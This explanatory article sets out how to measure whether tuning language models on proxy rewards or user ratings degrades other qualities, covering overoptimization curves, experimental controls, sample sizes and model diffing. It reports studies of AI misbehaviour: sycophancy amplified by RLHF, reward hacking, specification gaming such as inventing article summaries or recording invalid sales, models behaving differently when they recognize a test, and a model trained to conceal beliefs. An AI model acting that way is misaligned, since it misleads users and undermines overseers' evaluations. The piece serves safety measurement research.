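Developers also stop or reverse optimization when they see damage, which biases the record in the opposite direction. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 version of GPT-4o within days, so nobody knows what another month of training on the same user ratings would have done. If the developer in the example stopped as soon as quality returned to its starting level, the record would be 0, 1, 0, with no net harm.

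Stopping only the damaged runs is worse, because it can make the harm appear to reverse. Suppose a developer starts ten runs. Five follow the steady decline in the table, and the other five stay at 0. The true averages are 0, −0.5, −1 and −1.5. If the developer stops the five damaged runs after strength 2, only healthy runs reach strength 3, and the recorded averages are 0, −0.5, −1 and 0.

There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out. Public case reports probably contain too many systems optimized past their best point, while a company's own records may contain too many runs that somebody stopped in time.

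### Experiments that vary the strength

Researchers have known for some years that the rise-then-fall curve occurs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-n, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed

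d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With α = 2 and β = 1, this is the 2d − d² of the example. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it was a genuine forecast. But the gold score is a model's judgment, not people's. It is also what the proxies learned to imitate, so the experiment doesn't isolate a quality that the proxy left out.

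The scale on which a developer varies the strength can change the curve's apparent shape. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so strengths 1, 2 and 3 in the example correspond to choosing from about 6, 147 and 22,000 answers. A developer who tried 1, 100 and 10,000 answers would measure 0, 0.2 and −2.5. These results look like the flat-then-drop curve because the developer's tests missed the peak, which is at about six answers.

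A formula can fit the data well without being the right one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It tested the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. That formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. Since both of the better formulas can rise and then fall, the evidence for that shape is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

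The height of the peak depends on how good the proxy is. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger gold model. They then tested which function of M, the number of comparisons, best described the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. These results rule out the two faster-growing functions for that model but don't distinguish between the two slower ones. With two larger proxy models and error-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of M, so an amount of optimization that is safe with one proxy may be too much with another.

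In recent reinforcement learning runs, quality has followed several different curves over training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained against lists of medical grading criteria. Its score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. Accuracy fell from early on, but the test had only 84 examples, so the first drop amounts to five of them. The published curve also starts at step 15, so an earlier rise is possible. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which the curves stayed flat and no reward hacking appeared during training of the standard length. The researchers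 suspect that it would have appeared in much longer runs, but this has not been tested.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under the conditions it assumes, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. This rules out a curve that falls, recovers and falls again, but allows all three curves in the table.

### How one reward can help and then harm

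*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how the same reward can first reduce sycophancy and then increase it. In the paper's model, optimization multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose half of an assistant's original answers correct a user's mistake, and each of these has a reward of 1. The other half agree with the mistake. Of those, 99% have a reward of 0, and 1% are so charming that they have a reward of 3.

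| Strength (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 80% |

Weak optimization favors the corrections because their average reward is higher, but strong optimization favors the few charming answers because their reward is the highest. A developer who compared strengths 0 and 2 would conclude that the reward reduces sycophancy, while one who compared 0 and 3 would conclude that it increases sycophancy.

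The direction of the trend can also differ between prompts. Shapira and colleagues found that on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, public reward models gave a higher average score to responses that agreed with the mistake than to those that corrected it. When they applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others. An average over all the prompts could therefore stay flat while the assistant became steadily more sycophantic on about a third of them.

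### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures how often models score well by doing something their developers or users did not intend, using eight settings. In one, a model could invent a summary of a missing article. In another, it could record an invalid sale to meet a quota.

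Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This is good evidence that such training can make gaming more common, but each pair gives only two points, which leaves open whether the rate rises smoothly during training or jumps at certain moments.

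Not all of the "before" models started with zero optimization. The smallest increase came from OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the outputs of other reasoning models. Some of the increase may also come from greater skill, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

A separate experiment varied *reasoning effort*, or how much a finished model reasons before it acts. The abstract calls this "RL reasoning budget", which is easy to mistake for the amount of training. All six models gamed more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming.

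For the two Claude models, the researchers also tested no reasoning at all, and the rate was at least as high as at any other level. The results look like a steady increase if only low and high effort are compared, but more like a fall followed by a rise once the third point is included. The researchers suggest that reasoning a little may be qualitatively different from not reasoning. If so, a single scale of "more reasoning" is still misleading.

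### Forecasting the curve from human ratings

It would be useful to know the shape before optimizing anything. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a pool of texts that several people have already rated. They simulate optimization by giving more weight to texts with high proxy scores, then calculate how much the average human rating improves. For gentle optimization, the gain is approximately

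Ad + Bd²,

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. A depends on how closely the proxy follows the human ratings, and B describes how the curve bends. The running example has A = 2 and B = −1.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts, predicted the curve for the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table gives the average prediction errors at a KL divergence of 0.10, the strongest optimization in the main test. In every row except the second, one person's ratings served as the proxy for the other raters' judgment. The rows use different rating scales.

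| Texts and proxy | Average gain | Error using A only | Error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Both forecasts are far better than assuming no gain, and allowing for a bend noticeably improves the forecast in the first three rows. But between 25% and 53% of the uncertainty intervals for B included zero, depending on the dataset, so a single set of ratings often isn't enough to show that the curve bends.

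The larger limitation is the narrow range, which excludes even choosing the better of two answers, typically a KL divergence of about 0.19. In the running example, a KL divergence of 0.10 means d = 0.32, where quality is 0.53 and still rising toward its peak at d = 1. An accurate forecast over that range would show only improvement. Choi and colleagues are careful to treat a negative B as a sign that gains are slowing, not as a prediction that quality will fall.

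They also trained a real model on preferences, using another reward model in place of people, and compared its gain with the simulated gain at the same KL divergence. The real gain was 0.021, about half the simulated gain of 0.042. Reweighting a fixed pool takes little compute, but it doesn't fully replace training.

### The least that identifies a shape

Judging whether harm grows steadily requires measuring it in the unoptimized model and at several strengths of optimization, including weak ones, because harm may peak early. It also requires repeated runs at each strength, since two runs of the same recipe can give quite different results.

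In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show how much runs of the same training recipe can differ. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes and recorded when reward hacking first appeared in at least half of a model's answers. Eight of the recipes had ten runs each. When they used the median onset time of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the typical error was 24%.

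Averaging runs can produce a curve that no single run follows. If five runs each collapse suddenly, at steps 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300, their average declines in five even drops. Papers should therefore show each run's curve alongside the average. Checkpoints from one run help trace its path, but they are affected by the same chance factors, so they don't count as repeat runs.

Detecting a change in quality can take many runs. Suppose quality varies between runs with a standard deviation of one unit, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the one-unit rise between strengths 0 and 1 in the example. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 16 runs at each strength. With only three at each, the developer would usually miss the rise and might report that optimization never helped.

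An analysis has to keep runs that stop early and note when and why they stopped. When a run never reached the halfway mark, Deng and colleagues recorded its last step instead. The median is still correct as long as more than half of the runs reached that mark, but an average would be too early.

Comparisons should vary only the amount of optimization. Deng and colleagues found that four problem orders chosen with the help of their simulator delayed widespread hacking by 97% on average, compared with four ordinary orders of the same problems. Two models with equal numbers of training steps may therefore be at very different points on their curves. KL divergence isn't a universal scale either, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) accordingly warns against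 fitting one law to experiments with different tasks, graders and measures.

The last requirement is to test the monotone curve against alternatives that could fit better. Fitting a quadratic and looking for a peak isn't enough, because the fitted curve can peak even when quality has only leveled off. For example, if quality is 0, 3, 4 and 4 at strengths 0 to 3, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at a strength of about 2.4 and predicts a fall to 2.25 at strength 4. To claim a rise and fall, a researcher should show both a rise before the peak and a fall after it, preferably in runs that weren't used to locate the peak. To claim that harm is monotone, the researcher should show that the study would probably have detected an early improvement large enough to matter.

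When harm has been measured only before and after optimization, researchers can report the total change but not whether it was steady. Dividing that change by the number of training steps gives an average, which may not match the change at any single step.

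## Planning a measurement before optimization starts

A developer can collect much better evidence before tuning an assistant on user ratings than anyone can afterwards. The procedure has eight steps, and the developer should settle the first seven before looking at any results.

### 1. List the qualities that the score omits

The developer writes down each quality, how to measure it and how optimization will probably affect it. For example, accuracy on medication questions might fall, while arithmetic should stay the same and clarity should improve.

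A developer who measures only the qualities they suspect will get worse learns little about how often tuning harms a quality. If eight of ten get worse, the result mainly shows that the suspicions were good. Measuring qualities that should stay the same also helps to explain a loss. In the warmth experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), one of the five models, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 percentage points on a test of broad knowledge when it became warmer. The other four held steady, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain their extra errors on other tests.

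The list of what to measure should include situations as well as qualities. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 points on plain questions and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness.

Measures that respond quickly may track long-term goals poorly, even though they are tempting to choose. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The more often a metric showed a significant change, the less closely it tended to follow the long-term goal. For the assistant, the number of follow-up questions might change within a day, while injuries from bad medication advice are rare and slow to appear, so a list of quick measures would probably miss them.

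If the developer can think of 60 qualities but can test only 20, drawing the 20 at random makes the result a rough estimate for all 60. If five of the 20 got worse, the share of all 60 that got worse could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

### 2. Keep a baseline

Poultry researchers have kept an unusually good baseline. Breeders have selected meat chickens for fast growth for decades, but the University of Alberta maintains two lines that nobody has selected, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. Its researchers raised 180 chicks from each line and 180 from a 2005 commercial strain, with the same feed and housing. From about four weeks of age, the 1957 birds weighed roughly 21% as much as the 2005 birds, and the 1978 birds weighed roughly 43% as much.

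Because the researchers had live birds, they weren't limited to what people had thought to record in 1957. They found, for example, that females had more breast muscle for their size than males in the two later lines but not in the 1957 line. Including the 1978 line also let them look for changes that later reversed, which a comparison of only the 1957 and 2005 lines would have missed. Hearts were larger for a given body size in the 1978 birds than in the 1957 birds, but the 2005 birds didn't clearly differ from the 1957 ones. Abdominal fat increased between 1957 and 1978 and then fell by a smaller amount, although the evidence for the fall is borderline.

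Comparisons with an old baseline can also be misleading. The 1978 birds weighed 1,205 g at six weeks, about 130 g less than researchers had recorded for the original flock, so the line or its living conditions may have changed. All the birds also ate feed designed for the modern birds.

The assistant's developer should keep the untuned model, several *checkpoints* (copies saved during training), the test prompts, the standing instructions, the settings and the raw answers. With the checkpoints, the developer can test for a quality that nobody thought of until later. If the archived model is run on newer software, the developer can compare its new answers with the raw ones to check whether it still behaves as it used to. Storage is cheap, since a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter.

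Some developers publish such archives, which other researchers can use for their own questions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models released with the checkpoints and data from every stage of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with checkpoints from each major stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 checkpoints from OLMo 3 alone, starting with the untrained model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) compares the stages of several open families and records a digital fingerprint of each model it uses, a sensible precaution because a developer can replace a model's files without changing its name.

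Outsiders who study commercial models depend on what companies keep and share. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least the company's lifetime, and gives research on past models as one reason. The commitment doesn't include access or cover the checkpoints between releases. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but still offers it to developers on request. It hasn't committed to doing this for other models, because the cost grows with each one it serves.

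OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for the models it offers developers. o3, whose cheating METR measured, shuts down on December 11, 2026. GPT-5.1, the first model in OpenAI's account of the goblins, shuts down on April 1, 2027. An outsider who wants new answers from either model should collect them before its shutdown date, although OpenAI says it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity afterwards.

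### 3. Train a control group

If the tuned assistant is less accurate than its baseline, the cause may be training for higher ratings or just the extra training. A control group helps separate the two. It starts from the same model and gets equally hard training on the same prompts, but toward a different goal.

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the warm replies. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise of 7.4 points is well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, so someone who read only the abstract could overestimate the loss of accuracy on plain questions. The loss is still large relative to the original models' error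 rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%.

For its control group, the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used the same replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The preprint included cold versions of two models, and the published paper added a cold version of GPT-4o. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and their error rates were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the comparisons.

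Training two groups equally hard can be difficult. The researchers used the same settings for warm and cold training on the two open models that had cold versions. OpenAI's tuning service gave them less control over GPT-4o, and cold training was unstable, so they gave the warm version a learning rate (roughly, the size of each training step) 2.5 times the cold version's. The cold GPT-4o may have stayed accurate partly because its training was gentler.

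Identical settings don't guarantee equal optimization. If a model's usual style is already closer to cold than to warm, cold training will change it less. The developer should measure how far each group's answers have moved from the original model's, for instance using KL divergence.

For an assistant tuned on ratings, the control could be rewarded for something harmless, such as opening each answer with a one-sentence summary. Randomly shuffled ratings would be a weaker control, because they don't push the model consistently in any direction. Any goal, even writing summaries, might affect accuracy, so two different controls are better than one. The developer should also report how each control compares with the untuned model. If extra training of any kind lowers accuracy by five points, the tuned assistant and the control will look equally accurate even though both have become worse.

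### 4. Use several strengths and repeat the runs

Saving checkpoints during a single run provides models at several optimization strengths and requires little beyond storage. Ibrahim and colleagues saved their open models at eight points, from half a pass through the training data to ten passes. They reported accuracy only for the original models and the versions after two passes, by which point warmth had almost stopped rising.

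The later checkpoints could help explain the loss of accuracy. If accuracy stopped falling when warmth stopped rising, warmth would be the likely cause. If accuracy kept falling, prolonged training on a small set of replies would probably be part of the cause.

Grading more answers does not replace doing more training runs. The main analysis in the warmth experiment covers 439,792 graded answers from only ten models, five original and five warm. These answers are enough to measure each model's accuracy precisely, but the evidence that warmth training usually reduces accuracy comes from the five pairs. That evidence is reasonably good, because accuracy fell in all five. If training were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, accuracy would fall in all five pairs only about 3% of the time.

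Repeated runs are usually the largest expense. Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger OLMo 3 reasoning model in about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training, including trials of several settings, took about nine of those days, or at most $440,000 at the same price. A developer studying post-training can reuse the same base model, but 16 repeats of post-training would still cost up to $7 million.

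Repeating the experiment on a small model and confirming the result with one or two large runs takes less compute, but small models may respond differently. In the warmth experiment, Llama-8b was the only model that lost general knowledge.

### 5. Freeze and blind the grader

Ibrahim and colleagues graded the answers with one dated version of GPT-4o and checked its grades against human labels on 470 answers. Using a dated version kept the grader constant during the study, but nobody outside OpenAI can keep that version running. OpenAI will shut it down on January 14, 2027, less than nine months after the paper appeared, along with the warm and cold versions of GPT-4o. A developer who wants a grader to last should choose an open model and store a copy.

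The grader shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote an answer. Hiding the version's name is easy, but a warm tone is hard to disguise, and a grader may be more forgiving of errors in a friendly reply. Suppose both versions get 20% of questions wrong, and the grader overlooks one in ten of the original's errors but three in ten of the warm version's. The measured error rates are then 18% and 14%, so the warm version appears four percentage points better.

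To detect a grader's bias toward warm answers, people should check a sample of answers from each version and compare the grader's mistakes across versions. Half of the 470 labeled answers came from the test of harmful requests. If the researchers spread the other 235 evenly over the original and warm models, each model had about 23, which is enough to expose a bad grader but not a slight bias toward warmth.

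The plan should also say how to count unusual answers, such as refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of most of their analyses. This is reasonable for measuring errors among the answers given, but it would make an assistant that began refusing the hardest questions appear more accurate.

Finally, the developer has to keep the test questions out of the training data and avoid using the test scores to make decisions about training. If the developer releases the checkpoint that scored best out of 20, its score overstates how good it is, even if no test question entered the training data. Picking the quality that declined most out of 20 exaggerates its loss for the same reason.

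### 6. Set the sample size

The number of answers needed depends on how common the behavior is and on the smallest change worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with a two-sided 5% test, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers.

| Rate before | Rate after | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
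| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |

All of these except the third are relative increases of 50%. Detecting the same relative increase takes about ten times as many answers when the behavior is ten times rarer.

Ten answers to each of 770 prompts are less informative than one answer to each of 7,700 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.2, the 7,700 answers from 770 prompts carry about as much information as 7,700 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 2,750, independent answers. Giving both versions the same prompts recovers some of that loss, because the difficulty of each prompt then partly cancels out.

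When a test finds no cases, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound on the rate. A clean result on 7,700 answers is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 2,600. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million answers with no cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to extrapolate from smaller tests. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one later. The method estimates p, the probability of a dangerous answer, for each prompt. If the dangerous answer is one specific text, researchers can calculate p from the model's probabilities for each word. Otherwise, they must sample many answers to every prompt.

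They then convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten prompts with the highest scores:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

Here 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, so the line predicts how risky the worst prompt will be in a larger set of n prompts. It implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the worst prompt's −log p by the same factor.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3.

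| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the worst prompt | Chance of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

The developer would measure the top two rows and forecast the others. Low-risk prompts matter as well as the worst one, because small risks add up. If each of 100,000 prompts had a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance of at least one case would be 63%.

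The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. That may not hold if users adapt their prompts to the model or find new uses for it. The forecast also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail, which a small test can't guarantee. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, it also varies from sample to sample.

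Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, so a forecast for billions of prompts would go far beyond what they tested. The method can also take a lot of computation. When they estimated p by sampling, they used at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total.

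To measure degradation, the developer needs one forecast for the untuned model and another for the tuned one. If each forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten, the developer could easily miss a threefold increase in risk. Using the same prompts for both models may cancel some of the error, but the developer would have to test that.

### 7. Decide what counts as no degradation

To claim that a quality didn't get worse, the developer has to choose a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest loss that would still be acceptable.

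The margin should depend on the consequences. If the assistant answers a million medication questions a month, a two-percentage-point loss of accuracy means 20,000 more wrong answers each month. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller margin and a larger test.

If the margin is two points, the verdict depends on whether the whole 90% confidence interval is on one side of it. A 90% interval allows a 5% chance of error at each end.

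| Measured fall | Standard error | 90% interval for the fall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Within the margin |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | Unclear |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1.8 | A real loss, but within the margin |
| 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 to 5.0 | Degradation |

The top two rows have the same measured fall, but only the larger test justifies saying that accuracy held up. If accuracy is around 70% and tuning doesn't change it, a test with this two-point margin needs about 6,500 independent questions per version for an 80% chance of a clear result. A one-point margin needs about 26,000.

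Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can easily excuse whatever they find. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the cold models as performing similarly to or better than the originals, although the largest rise in errors was 3 points. If they had set a margin in advance, it would be clear whether a 3-point rise counts as similar.

Small losses can also add up. If ten updates in a row each lower accuracy by 1.5 points, every one passes but the assistant ends up 15 points worse. The developer should therefore compare each update with a fixed archived version as well as with the previous one.

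### 8. Publish every listed quality

The developer publishes a result for every quality on the original list, with the number of answers, the interval and the margin. Readers need the results for unchanged qualities to calculate what share of the listed qualities degraded. The report also includes runs that crashed or stopped early.

If the developer published the list before training, outsiders could check that nothing was later removed from it. OpenAI has done something similar by preregistering forecasts of misbehavior before a model's release. If publishing a particular test would help attackers or reveal the questions, the developer can still describe the quality in general terms and report the result.

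The list can change for good reasons, such as when a test turns out to be broken or someone notices an important quality halfway through. The developer should report such changes and keep qualities added later separate, because people may have added them after seeing signs of trouble.

### The costs

Few developers will have the resources to run the whole procedure for every update. If they have to choose, they should preserve the baseline first, because doing so takes little effort and the baseline is the hardest part to recreate later. They can save repeated runs for more important changes, such as a new reward.

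Privacy limits which conversations a developer should keep. Real conversations show how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, but they can also reveal private details, such as which medicines people take. The developer could grade the conversations and then delete them, keeping only the scores, but nobody could later check them for a quality that wasn't graded. Donated conversations avoid some of the privacy problem, though people who donate may not be typical users.

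Developers may also be tempted to train on a test that works. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together as a possible remedy for the loss they found. This may well make a better assistant, but accuracy on the rewarded questions would then be part of the proxy. The developer would need a separate accuracy test, preferably with a different format and grader, to find out whether the improvement extends beyond those questions.

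The results can be misleading if the assistant behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose two versions both misbehave in 2% of ordinary conversations but only 0.5% of conversations they recognize as tests. If the old version recognizes 20% of the test prompts and the new one recognizes 80%, their measured rates are 1.7% and 0.8%. The new version appears to misbehave less than half as often, although the rate for users is the same.

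More realistic prompts make a test harder for the model to recognize. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote medical exam questions about "a 15-year-old boy" as questions about the user's brother. Real conversations are probably the hardest to recognize as tests, but using them for a more reliable measurement may mean giving up some user privacy. The developer should still estimate how often each version of the model recognizes the test, because a difference between versions could explain the apparent change in behavior.

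## Looking for changes nobody thought to list

A developer who lists qualities before tuning can include only those somebody has thought of. Nobody would have listed goblins, and some testers of GPT-4o could say only that the model felt slightly off. Developers can instead compare two versions of a model and then name the differences. Researchers call this *model diffing*, after the programs that show what changed between two versions of a file.

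### Comparing the answers

The simplest methods need only the text that the two versions write. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use these steps:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and both versions answer the same prompts.
2. They set some prompts in each group aside. From the rest, they show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the versions differ.
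3. Another language model reads that description and one answer to a reserved prompt, without knowing which version wrote it. It scores which version the answer fits better.
4. The description passes if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would. A statistical correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the descriptions that pass to about 5%.

The reserved prompts, like a fresh sample of questions, filter out differences that appeared only by luck. The method is also cheap, at about $0.09 to propose and test each description, or about $18 for 200.

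A description that passes helps to tell the versions apart, but parts of it may be false. The descriptions tend to combine several differences, such as tone, caution and step-by-step reasoning, and a description may pass because of only one of them. A developer who cares about a particular difference should test it separately.

A small sample can easily miss a rare change. If a new behavior appears in 3.4% of answers, a sample of 20 has a 50% chance of containing at least one example. If it appears in one answer in 1,000, the chance is 2%.

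*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses more answers, in 1,000 pairs that respond to real users' prompts. A language model lists the differences within each pair. A program then groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group as one difference.

Kempf and colleagues also argue that a useful reported difference should hold on new prompts, be interesting, and have a suitable level of abstraction. "Uses the '|' character more often" is too narrow to help much, while "gives better responses" is too vague. They use three language models to rate interest and abstraction from 1 to 5, and acknowledge that these ratings are subjective.

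Two numbers measure whether a difference holds on new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which a judge sees the difference at all. *Accuracy* is how often, in those cases, the difference points to the right version. Earlier work merged the two into one net score (right minus wrong), which can make very different results look the same. A difference that appears in 3.4% of cases and is always right scores 3.4 points, but so does one that appears in every case and is right 51.7% of the time, even though the first might be dangerous advice and the second might be close to noise.

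### Comparing what happens inside

Other methods look for differences in a model's internal activity. While a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. A concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many of them, and the patterns overlap, so a single number rarely means much by itself.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a much larger dictionary. These patterns are called *features*, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as religious writing or the layout of a table. Kempf and colleagues tested a feature-based method in which a third model reads both versions' answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often for one version than for the other. This method also needs only the answers.

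A *crosscoder* uses the internal activity of the two models being compared. It learns one dictionary for both, in which each feature has a pattern for model A and a pattern for model B. If the patterns have lengths a and b, the ratio

a / (a + b)

is about 0.5 for a feature the models share and about 1 for a feature that only A has. Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a shared feature helps to rebuild the activity of both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counteract this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation where 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model, their version found more of those concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, since a reviewer can discard a false alarm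 but can't examine a feature that never came up.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use features. It runs both versions of the model on ordinary web text and compares the scores that each assigns to every possible next *token*, meaning a word or a piece of one. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each, which gives 30,000 lists. A model tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score in a text about tax law, even though it would never write the word there. Diff Mining can therefore detect changes too weak to show in the answers, but it requires access to the scores, which outsiders often don't have for commercial models.

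### Tests with planted or known changes

To measure how much a method misses, researchers need to test it on a change they already know about, and most plant one. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead used training procedures whose side effects earlier research had documented. Their method, MNEME, uses a crosscoder to find features that tuning strengthened or weakened. It then labels those features with a language model and uses the labels to predict where the tuned model's behavior got worse.

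| Study | Known change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | 36 personas, added through instructions | Recovered all 36 in each of four runs |
| Kempf and colleagues | Training on risky financial advice | Both methods found it |
| Kempf and colleagues | Training to assume that the user is a woman | Neither method found it |
| Kocher and colleagues | 52 false beliefs about how AI is graded | Tokens related to at least a third |
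| Kassem and colleagues | Subjects damaged by removing knowledge about weapons | 92% to 98% accuracy in three models |
| Kassem and colleagues | Harmful behavior after training on insecure code | 68% accuracy |

The perfect score for personas comes from an easy test. Pope and colleagues chose personas that show clearly in writing and counted a persona as recovered if any of up to 35 descriptions matched it. On average, 65% of the groups of prompts produced a match.

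The hidden assumption about gender was much harder to find, because both methods read only the tuned model's answers to the test prompts, and those answers never stated it. Both methods correctly reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the training, not the change the researchers had planted.

In the financial test, the harmful-advice difference had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 new prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Across all their experiments, Kempf and colleagues found that the differences reported by the two methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method described differences more abstractly, while the feature-based method was better at identifying particular tokens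 and symbols. The simpler language-model method seems a sensible place to start for a developer who mainly wants a readable list of changes.

The false beliefs in the Diff Mining test concerned reward models, which score outputs during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had also been trained to conceal the beliefs, but "chocolate" still ranked eighth among the boosted tokens. An auditor who saw only that word would not know what the model believed about chocolate, whereas Kocher and colleagues already had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to it. "A third" is therefore the share of beliefs for which the method gave a clue, whether or not an auditor could have worked out the belief from it.

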